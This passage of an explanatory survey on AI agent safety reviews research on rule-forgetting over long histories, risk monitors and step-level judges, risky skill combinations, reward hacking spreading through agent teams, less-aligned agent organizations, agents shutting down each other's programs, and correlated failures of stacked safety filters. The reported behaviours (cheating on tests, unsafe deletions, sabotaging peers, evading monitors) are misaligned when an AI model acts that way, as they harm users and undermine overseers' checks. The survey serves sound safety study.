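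The objection is right that the uncertainty moves into the conditions that the proofs assume. In the TaxiNet studies, they show that the aircraft is safe if the estimates stay within certain limits, or that it is safe with a certain probability if the errors occur at certain rates. A proof cannot establish whether these conditions hold on a given morning, which depends on the camera, the weather and how closely the taxiway resembles the images in the dataset.

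Defenders of the approach can reply that engineers can measure and monitor an explicit assumption, and the TaxiNet work supports them. Engineers could not test whether the network "sees correctly", but they can check on any labelled image whether it "gives an estimate that makes the controller turn left". Boeing used requirements of this kind to help specify what the network should do. Measuring the error rates also revealed how dangerous darkness was.

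But the measurements cover only the conditions that an expert thought to list. The pooled figure would have hidden the effect of darkness if nobody had separated the images by lighting, and the bounds do not apply in fog if fog is not on the list. A monitor can help with unexpected conditions, but only if they affect something it observes. The reply therefore justifies doing the proof, because the proof shows engineers what to measure, but the resulting guarantee is only as reliable as their data.

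Researchers often omit the assumption this reply depends on. In the papers Li and colleagues reviewed, assumptions about perception appeared less often with safety guarantees than with guarantees about performance or feasibility.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses *perception contracts* to make such assumptions precise. A contract gives a range of possible estimates for each situation. The range must be wide enough to contain the vision network's actual outputs, and narrow enough that the controller stays within its invariant set whichever estimate in the range it receives. The earlier guarantee that the distance sensor's reading is within 2 m of the true distance is a simple contract. Researchers have built these contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. The data can show that the range has contained every output so far, but can't prove that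 it always will.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) accounts for that weakness in its guarantee. It calibrates a margin on recorded errors, as in the pedestrian example, but lets the margin vary with the system's state. A reachability tool then checks the closed loop for a fixed period, allowing for any error within the margin. This gives a probability of safety over that period, but the probability holds only if future errors resemble the recorded ones.

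### Controllers as large as language models

None of these studies verified a controller the size of a language model, which can have billions of parameters. The largest network that Zhou and Tripakis checked had 2,048 neurons, and it steered an object with two state variables. Teuber and colleagues worked with harder physics and reached 270 neurons. They describe this as close to the limit for properties that cover a network's entire range of inputs.

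The TaxiNet methods can handle a network of any size because they don't depend on its internals. The same idea applies to the agent with access to confidential files and email. The weakest assumption about its language model is that the model never emails an outsider after reading a confidential file, and the two-state automaton described earlier enforces this however large the model is. But the calculation needs a model of everything around the network and a manageable list of the network's possible outputs. There are too many possible email texts to list, and there is no transition table for how the recipients will behave.

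*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a research agenda for physical systems that contain *foundation models*, large, general-purpose networks that include language models. It proposes verifying the components separately and combining the results with assume-guarantee reasoning, but warns that contracts are not enough if information changes meaning as it passes between components. If a language model plans "approach slowly" and a speed controller needs a number, some component has to translate the plan into a number. Both the model and the controller can meet their contracts even if the translation is wrong, as when the simulator turned "brake" into an instruction to accelerate.

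## Experiments on AI agents over long tasks

There is no transition table for a language model working in someone's inbox, so researchers run agents many times and count the failures. To test whether the length of a run matters, they have to vary it while keeping the task the same. Shen and colleagues did this for GHOST, the failure in which an agent breaks a rule from much earlier in the conversation.

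### Rules stated many turns earlier

In one of the 103 tasks, a user asks an agent to back up a file of experimental data and then delete it. The conversation moves on to the literature of Kyoto, Japanese writing and Bauhaus architecture. Finally, the user asks the agent to resume the earlier task and delete the file. An agent that deletes it without a backup has completed the task unsafely. The other tasks involve email, finance, calendars and devices, network requests and scripts. Nobody in them attacks the agent or tries to mislead it.

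Each task has four versions. The history before the final request is either short or contains about 6,000 tokens of unrelated conversation (a token is a word or part of a word), and the final request either repeats the rule or leaves it out. Shen and colleagues ran every version five times on seven models. The table shows how often the agent completed the task unsafely.

| Model | Short history, rule repeated | Short history, rule left out | Long history, rule repeated | Long history, rule left out |
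|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 1% to 12.4% when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule. Neither condition alone raised it.

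The final request repeats the earlier one without its rule, but it always refers back to the earlier task, which suggests the user hasn't dropped the rule. The same wording after a short history led GPT-5.5 to only 1% unsafe completions, so the wording alone doesn't explain the result.

The GHOST rate can be lower than the rate in the last column because it counts only cases where the same model completed the task safely when the user repeated the rule after the same long history. The GHOST rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, between 6.8% and 9.1% for the other four large models, and 27.8% for the small Qwen3.5-4B. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 is 6.4% to 17.1%, so the experiment doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 is worse than the other large models.

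Shen and colleagues also tested a program that stores each rule when the user states it and adds it to later requests where it applies. For Qwen3.5-4B, this alone cut unsafe completions from 31.1% to 4.3%. A separate check, which blocks the deletion until a backup exists, cut them to 2.1%, and using both cut them to 1.9%. With both, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs, and its safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. Those runs covered only 103 different tasks, so a failure rate of a percent or two is still possible on new tasks.

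Less selective methods did worse. With Qwen3.5-4B, a keyword search of the history left the unsafe completion rate at 16.5%, and one method that summarised the history raised it to 35.3%. With a method that already had the correct rule, the rate was 0.4%. The agent needed one particular sentence from the history, much as the checker for the confidential file needed only one bit.

The experiment compares only two lengths, so it can't show how the risk grows as a history gets longer. The long histories also consist of idle conversation. An agent that has spent hours on a project has a context full of its own relevant work, which might obscure an early rule more or less than idle conversation does.

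### Permitted actions that lead to a violation

Dhodapkar and Pishori studied violations that build up from actions a checker would approve one at a time, whereas in the GHOST tasks a single action breaks a rule. They describe the state of a run by the most sensitive data the agent has seen (five levels), the most powerful kind of tool it has used (four levels) and whether its actions can be undone (three levels). Twelve rules sort the 60 combinations into five risk states: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, a run is in the mild state if the agent has read sensitive data. If the agent then sends something over the network that it can't take back, the run enters the violated state.

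The first two levels never go down during a run, so the state reflects what happened earlier. Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 runs to estimate the probability of moving from each state to each other state, then calculated the chance of a violation within the next five steps. In research and communication tasks, that chance was already 85% from the mild state. In system administration and debugging, it was below 5% from every state.

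The monitor raises an alarm when the calculated chance of a violation passes a threshold. On 72 other runs, it raised an alarm in 36 of the 38 that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps beforehand, and in 4 of the 34 that were safe.

Much of this accuracy may come from knowing the type of task. Of the 200 runs on data handling and communication, 180 ended in a violation, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged all 200 before they started would catch 97% of the violations and flag 12% of the safe runs. The monitor caught 95% of the violations and also flagged 12% of the safe runs, so the test provides little evidence that tracking an agent's risk state is more useful than knowing the task type alone.

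The study is also small, with an average of nine runs on each of the 40 tasks. Dhodapkar and Pishori split the runs, rather than the tasks, between training and testing, so the monitor had probably seen most of the test tasks during training. Nineteen further runs with a smaller model, Claude Haiku, produced similar violation rates, but they are too few to establish whether other models behave the same way.

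Under the estimated probabilities, every agent eventually commits a violation because the model has no state for an agent that finishes its task and stops. Dhodapkar and Pishori say this conclusion applies only to agents that run indefinitely without supervision.

### More turns under pressure

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of turns directly. In one scenario, an agent handles a building permit. A summary states that the building has passed every inspection, but the records show that the fire inspectors still have to return. A second language model plays an impatient user who presses the agent to close the case. A run counts as unsafe if the agent oversteps its role, for instance by closing the case before the reinspection.

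Jia and colleagues ran each of 180 scenarios twice, once with a limit of 4 turns and once with a limit of 10, using the same agent both times. They drew 70 of the scenarios from two categories that they expected to be sensitive to length: "long-horizon instability", in which errors build up over many steps, and "objective drift", in which the agent gradually abandons its original goal.

| Scenarios | Number | Unsafe with up to 4 turns | Unsafe with up to 10 turns |
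|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Objective drift | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| All other categories | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% |

The increases for all scenarios and for long-horizon instability are only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035 and 0.031). They can't be attributed to length alone, because the simulated user adapts to each reply. Six more turns allow up to six more attempts at persuasion, as well as a longer history.

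A language model, GPT-5.4, also decided which runs were unsafe. When people labelled 160 runs from the main experiment, their individual labels matched the model's 78% of the time, and two people who labelled the same run agreed 80% of the time. Random errors of this size would tend to hide a real difference. However, people checked only four-turn runs, so they would not have noticed if the model judged longer runs more strictly.

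The risk rose from 43.3% over 4 turns to 49.4% over 10, below the 76% expected if every turn carried the same risk in every scenario. Some runs ended before the limit, which explains part of the gap. Scenarios also differ, and the agents that give way easily probably do so early. In 93 of the 170 unsafe runs that Jia and colleagues analysed, the first unsafe action came within two turns.

### Whether the hazard rate is constant

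The largest body of data on task length is about whether agents succeed, not whether they are safe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a person. Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of these data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of human work, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the time horizon is the half-life. The agent would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its time horizon.

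In February 2026, Ord gave up the hypothesis of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/s)^k). The hazard rate is constant if k = 1 and falls during the task if k is less than 1. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

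The difference matters most when users need high reliability. An agent with a time horizon of 10 hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to about 9 minutes if its hazard rate were constant, but only on tasks of up to about half a minute if k = 0.6. Ord adds that a differently shaped curve fits the data slightly better and predicts a limit 20 times longer, so nobody knows the true figure.

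The curves also don't show what happens within a task. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests that a task's length may simply measure its difficulty, as a chess rating measures a player's strength. Agents could then fail more often at longer tasks because those tasks are harder, even if risk doesn't accumulate minute by minute.

Even if risk does accumulate, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that we can't tell from METR's curves whether the hazard rate falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failure per minute on half of all tasks and 10% on the rest. It then succeeds on 63% of 10-minute tasks and 18% of 100-minute tasks. Someone who assumed a single constant rate would predict from the 63% that the agent succeeds on about 1% of 100-minute tasks. Seeing 18% instead, they would conclude that the hazard rate falls, although it is constant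 in every task. Zhao proves that curves like METR's are also compatible with a hazard rate that rises during each task.

If the hazard rate is constant, four runs of the same 15-minute task are as likely to all succeed as one run of an equally difficult hour-long task. The time horizon for four successes out of four should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data, including the updated version, in which that horizon was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Taken at face value, this suggests that the hazard rate rises during a task.

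That reading assumes that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one, and Zhao's own experiments contradict this. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons before it answers, a number and a list of operations to carry out in order. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. With gpt-oss-20b, another small reasoning model, doubling the problem from 48 to 96 steps lowered accuracy on the first 48 by 31.5 percentage points.

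The longer input lowered Qwen3-8B's score more than the request for more answers did. In an experiment where the gap was 9.5 points, longer lists of numbers added 11.5 points to the gap, the request for more answers added 1.3, and an extra sentence in some of the prompts reduced it by 3.3. This fits the GHOST result, in which unrelated conversation was enough to weaken a rule.

Zhao also measured the hazard rate within single runs, which requires no comparison between tasks. If the rate were constant for each problem, the share of runs without an error after 48 steps would be the square of the share after 24. For Qwen3-8B, the actual share was almost 50 percentage points lower, so errors became much more frequent in the second 24 steps.

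One possible cause is that errors lead to more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost every model got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best one tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

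They scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, so an old error did not automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even after a history without errors, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. These errors also reduced the accuracy of larger models, but not of models that reason before they answer.

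The rise that Zhao found must have another cause, because it concerns the first wrong answer in each run, when there are none to copy. Direct measurements within a run therefore give two reasons to expect the hazard rate to rise, and reasoning seems to remove one of them. However, both experiments used simple arithmetic, and neither shows how large the effect is for the best current agents on real work.

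### Task failure and harm

An agent can complete its task and still cause harm, as when it deletes the file without a backup, while an agent that gives up halfway may cause none. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B made no meaningful progress in half of its runs with a long history and no repeated rule. Its GHOST rate was 8.5%, lower than GPT-5.5's, partly because a run counts as a GHOST case only if the agent completes the task.

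Competence and safety can also go together. In part of Jia and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 0.9% of runs and completed the task at least partly in 53.6%. Llama-3.3-70B acted unsafely in 92.9% and completed the task at least partly in 16.5%. A longer time horizon therefore doesn't show whether an agent has become safer, but it lets people give the agent longer tasks, which contain more opportunities for harm.

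The safety experiments don't settle how the hazard rate for harm changes over hundreds of steps. Dhodapkar and Pishori's runs had at most 25 steps, Jia and colleagues' had at most 10 turns, and each of Shen and colleagues' tasks contained one sensitive action.

### Judging a step or a whole run

A judge that sees only the current action can't tell an email that leaks a file from a harmless one. Showing it the earlier actions gives it the missing information, but it may still use that information badly. Dhodapkar and Pishori tested this with Claude Haiku as the judge. When it saw one action at a time, it caught 20 of the 38 violating runs and raised false alarms on 13 of the 34 safe ones. When it also saw the three most recent actions, it caught 22 and raised false alarms on 16. These differences are too small to show whether the context helped or hurt. An agent can also easily take more than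 three actions between reading a file and sending an email, in which case the judge wouldn't see that the agent had read the file.

*TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge the whole run. One language model condenses the run into 16 vectors (lists of numbers), which it learns to fill with evidence of danger. A second model reads the original run and the vectors, and decides whether the run was safe. The paper compares this method with MAGE, which updates a memory after each step and so may discard an early clue before its importance is clear.

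On the ASSEBench benchmark, TRACE caught 85% to 89% of unsafe runs, depending on the underlying model, while MAGE caught 70% to 81%. TRACE was also more accurate overall, so it did not catch more merely by flagging more runs. On a benchmark of long conversations, MAGE's safety score fell from 78% to 55% as the context grew, while TRACE's fell from 79% to 76%. Much of the accuracy comes from training, though. On another benchmark, ordinary fine-tuning without any special memory raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 61% to 90%.

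A judge that reviews a run only after it ends can detect a leak but can't prevent it. To prevent a leak, the judge has to assess each action before the agent carries it out, using only the history so far. Each assessment is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe actions and its errors are independent, it interrupts 64% of safe 20-step runs.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that existing judges differ widely in how they trade false alarms against missed violations. AgentDoG recognised 98.8% of unsafe cases but only 26.5% of safe ones, while TS-Guard recognised 74.7% and 94.4% respectively. Judging complete runs well also did not carry over to judging single actions. AgentDoG averaged 74% accuracy on benchmarks of complete runs but 53% on benchmarks of single actions, compared with 84% for TS-Guard on the single-action benchmarks.

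StepGuard, which judges whether an agent's actions are safe, was trained on pairs of runs that share the same history until the agent acts safely in one and unsafely in the other. The training data also include harmless runs with the same tools, so that StepGuard doesn't learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself. It averaged 83% on complete runs and 85% on single actions. In one comparison of training methods, it recognised 86.4% of unsafe cases and 78.4% of safe ones, so it raised false alarms in more than a fifth of safe cases.

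Zheng and colleagues then let StepGuard block a working agent's actions. Across two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent to find, StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77%, and the agent's score on legitimate tasks fell by only 2.8 points. On a third benchmark, which includes openly harmful requests, it cut the score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

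## Experiments and measurements on combined tools, safeguards and agents

To measure how often combinations like those in Spera's theorem occur in practice, researchers have to test the parts separately as well as together. If an agent misbehaves with two tools, the combination is the cause only if the agent behaves well with each tool alone.

### Skills that pass inspection one at a time

Many agents can install *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts, often written by other users. Security scanners usually inspect one skill at a time. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured what these scans miss, using a method called SkillReact.

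Researchers downloaded 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, and searched the text and code of each one for signs of eight capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network. They also listed ten dangerous combinations of these capabilities. For example, a system that can both read files and send data could leak the files. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 contained a dangerous combination on their own. The other 651 did not, and they form 211,575 possible pairs. An agent with both skills in a pair has the capabilities of both, and in 47,075 pairs (22.25%) those capabilities included at least one dangerous combination.

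Most of these alarms are false. The scanner looks for words and fragments of code, so the phrase "no API keys needed" can count as access to credentials. Two language models and then a human auditor examined 200 alarms, 20 for each dangerous combination, and the auditor judged 39 to be real. After weighting each combination by how common it is, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18.2% of all alarms are real (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

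This percentage applies to alarms, and one pair can set off several. For example, a pair that can access credentials, read files and send data matches three of the ten combinations. The 47,075 flagged pairs set off 78,878 alarms in total. If flagged pairs are real risks as often as alarms are, about 4% of pairs are risky (18.2% of 22.25%). The share could be lower if the real alarms are concentrated in pairs that set off several. It could also be as high as 6.8%, but no higher, because 18.2% of 78,878 is about 14,400 real alarms and every risky pair must account for at least one.

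If 4% of pairs are risky, a user who installed ten of these skills at random would have 45 pairs, about two of them risky on average. The estimate leaves out risks the scanner didn't flag. It also depends on a single auditor, who saw the language models' verdicts before deciding and upheld every verdict the models agreed on.

A risky pair of skills can do harm only if the agent uses it harmfully. Wang and colleagues installed skills that together let an agent download a script from the internet and run it, then directly asked Claude models to do so. Haiku 4.5 issued all the commands in all nine trials. Opus 4.7 issued only the download command in eight trials and refused in the other, while Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

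To find out whether the skills made any difference, they sent the same request to six models from other companies and varied the skills.

| Installed skills | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from a dangerous pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from that pair | 11 of 18 |
| Two unrelated skills | 12 of 18 |
| The dangerous pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills installed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination of skills determines what an agent can do, while the model determines whether the agent does it. Their trials support the claim about the model better than the claim about skills. The six models in the table had no tools and only wrote replies. The Claude models had a command line, which can download and run a script without any skills.

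The request was also explicit, so the control doesn't cover an agent that does harm by accident, like the one that read a confidential file and then emailed a summary. For such cases, Wang and colleagues propose checking the combined capabilities of all installed skills whenever a user adds a new one. The check takes less than a millisecond, but if four in five alarms are false, users may learn to ignore them.

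### Updates that pass their tests separately

An agent's *harness* is the software around the model, including its skills, memory, prompts and tools. Some harnesses now update themselves from experience. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* examines whether two updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, one update might add Bob to the group of people who may use the bank accounts in the agent's memory, and another might add a new account to that memory. Neither update alone gives Bob access to the new account, but together they do.

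The researchers ran an agent based on the model Qwen3-32B in four configurations: with the original harness, with each update alone, and with both updates. They counted a case only if the first three runs were safe and the agent could still do its task with either update alone. A violation with both updates suggests that the updates interact. An agent can fail at random, so the researchers checked the agent's actions for evidence that the combination caused the violation. Repeating each configuration many times would be a stronger check.

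The table shows the results on three sets of test tasks, along with the number of failures that remained under different safeguards.

| | AgentDojo | Agent-SafetyBench | Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where both updates passed separately | 157 | 11 | 1,243 |
| Unsafe with both updates | 22 (14.0%) | 2 (18.2%) | 19 (1.5%) |
| Remaining after retesting the whole harness at each update | 6 | 1 | 5 |
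| Remaining when a checker examines every action | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remaining with the paper's monitor | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of actions the monitor checks | 33.6% | 20.1% | 24.6% |

These failures show that testing updates separately is not enough, but we can't infer from these rates how often updates conflict in general. All the AgentDojo cases, for example, combine variants of one request to calculate a refund with only 11 updates.

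Testing every pair of updates can also miss unsafe combinations. On AgentDojo, the researchers found 138 sets of three updates in which every update and every pair was safe. In 15 of them, the agent became unsafe with all three updates. On Agent Security Bench, this happened in 3 of 578 sets. Testing all combinations soon becomes impractical, since 100 updates can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three.

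The monitor avoids this by keeping a list of combinations that could plausibly interact. Each new update adds candidates to the list, and a small language model removes the implausible ones. When every part of a listed combination is active in the same decision, the monitor checks the agent's action before it takes effect. This added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. Retesting the whole harness left more failures than the monitor did, because a test can reveal an interaction only if it activates all the updates involved. The monitor can also miss an interaction if the combination is not on its list.

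### Cheating that spreads between agents

Whole agents can also be components of a larger system. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that testing models one at a time can understate what they can do together. Being in a group can also change how an agent behaves.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check marked that code as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

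Across 17 experiments, Vaid ran 20,111 agents, most of them on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. This comparison overstates the effect of the group because the teams also received information that the lone agents did not, so Vaid tested the differences separately.

| What the agent received | Share that cheated |
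|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| An empty team record | 6% |
| No team, but a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| An accepted cheat, presented as the agent's own earlier attempt | 86% |
| The same cheat, presented as a teammate's work | 100% |

The sentence about acceptance explains why 33% of team members cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. That result does not hold when compared with a fair single-agent baseline. Most of the later increase doesn't depend on teammates either, since agents cheated almost as often when the accepted cheat seemed to be their own rather than a teammate's.

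A team of agents is more likely than a single agent to produce a cheat, and it has a way to pass the cheat on. If each of 16 agents has a 7% chance of cheating and they decide independently, the chance that at least one cheats is about 69%. All the others can then see that cheat in the shared record.

Rejecting cheats gave only partial protection, because the rejected code still influenced other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left them in the record, and 34% of the agents that then read the record cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate helped more if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted.

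How far cheating spreads also depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of agents that cheated on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

### Organizations of agents and single agents

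*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared organizations of agents with a single agent running the same model. In its 12 tasks, business goals conflicted with ethical ones. Ten tasks were to write consulting proposals for situations in which US regulators had taken action against real companies. In one, a bank wants to increase its profits from loans. The other two tasks were to write software.

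With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations of agents did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the consulting tasks, Shen and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving the single agent a list of the organization's roles and asking it to simulate a discussion among them. Single agents also refused more tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Leaving out refusals reduced the ethics gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. Human raters, who judged the effects of carrying out each proposal, also found the organizations' proposals less ethical.

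The gap therefore remains for Opus 4.1 when compared with a fair baseline, but it varies by model. The table shows how much lower the organizations scored on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Deciding which patients to treat for sepsis | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Recommending news articles | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With GPT-4.1, there was little or no gap in most tasks because the single agents scored poorly too.

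A follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), found no trend of better models solving the problem, although the results above might suggest one. It used a version of the sepsis task in which agents had to write a program that decides whom to treat. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would alone cost $108,000, or $1,080 per patient.

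A team of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases than a single agent. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and only 1 to 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of a team on a different task.

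Srinivasan and colleagues also ran a single agent with two extra sentences that made it responsible for safety. This baseline helps judge remedies, because a remedy that mentions safety might work only by reminding the agents to care about it. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated agent with authority to fix any part of the program. It brought the teams into the range of the two single-agent baselines.

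This fits the cause Srinivasan and colleagues identified. Agents in teams tended to stay within their own assignments, so they were less likely to check the whole program for safety problems and more likely to ignore or excuse the ones they found. Each agent may have followed its instructions correctly, but nobody was responsible for the result.

A group of agents can also look less capable when the comparison is fair. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 cooperating agents found 266 software vulnerabilities, and agents working separately found 21. But the cooperating agents used about four times as much text and could search anywhere, while the separate agents could search only assigned parts of the code. Within those parts, both sets of agents found similar numbers of vulnerabilities per unit of text.

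In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents made worse choices than a single agent with the same information. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that showed the other was better were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

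Some failures happen only in groups of agents. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Each instruction was harmless on its own, but the three agents could not all succeed. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

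In another test, agents competed to run their own jobs on a system that could run only a limited number. They sent requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

### Safeguards that miss the same cases

Agents that run the same model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently named their branch of a software project "mvp-game-loop". If safeguards are this similar, adding a second one may help much less than you would expect from its error rate.

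Suppose two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 0.01% of harmful requests get past both. If they always miss the same requests, 1% get past both. In general, the share that gets past both is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the second filter's miss rate on the requests the first one missed. If the second filter misses 30% of those requests, 0.3% of harmful requests get past both, 30 times as many as if the misses were independent.

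A formula from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) describes cases between these extremes. It gives each model a hidden score on each question:

Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

Here U is a factor that all the models share, ξ is each model's own random variation, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two models. Both U and ξ follow a standard normal distribution. A model makes an error when its score falls below a threshold. Applied to two filters that each miss 1% of harmful requests, the formula gives these results:

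| Correlation ρ | Share that gets past both filters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.13% |
| 0.8 | 0.38% |
| 1 | 1% |

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions of a program written by different people fail independently, as software engineers had hoped. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions from the same specification. Each version was highly reliable, but in a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

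Language models from different companies also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. When two models both answered a question wrong in one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

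After reviewing recent multi-agent incidents, Anderson recommends using monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch. Kim and colleagues' data suggest that this helps only a little. Being from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 2 percentage points on those questions, so most of the agreement remains when the companies differ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear benefit from mixing families. When 15 small models estimated unknown quantities, their average errors on each question had a correlation of about 0.65 by measures that limit the effect of outliers. Models from the same family were not detectably more similar than others.

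Shared errors also affect models that judge other models. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model marks that mistake as correct. A monitor may overlook an agent's mistake for the same reason.

But agreement on wrong answers doesn't show how often two filters fail together. A filter either blocks a request or allows it, so two filters that are both wrong about a request always agree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more relevant figure: all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of its questions. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have been wrong on just 0.003% of questions, even if each model had been right only half the time.

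How a system combines its safeguards also matters. In the same study, the majority answer of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Similarly, a majority vote among filters can discard a correct objection from one of them. Blocking a request when any filter objects would avoid this, but it would also block every harmless request that any filter wrongly rejects.

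These studies tested question answering rather than safety filters. Developers can measure joint failures directly by running both filters on the same harmful requests and counting how many get past both. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.01% do, they would need to test about 30,000 harmful requests with no joint misses. The result would still apply only to requests like those in the test, and attackers look for requests that both filters miss.

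## What accident and incident investigations show

Two safeguards can also fail because they conflict. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. An air traffic controller in Zurich had told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance system TCAS, which both aircraft carried, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both aircraft descended, because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS.

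### Opposite instructions over Überlingen

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
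| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
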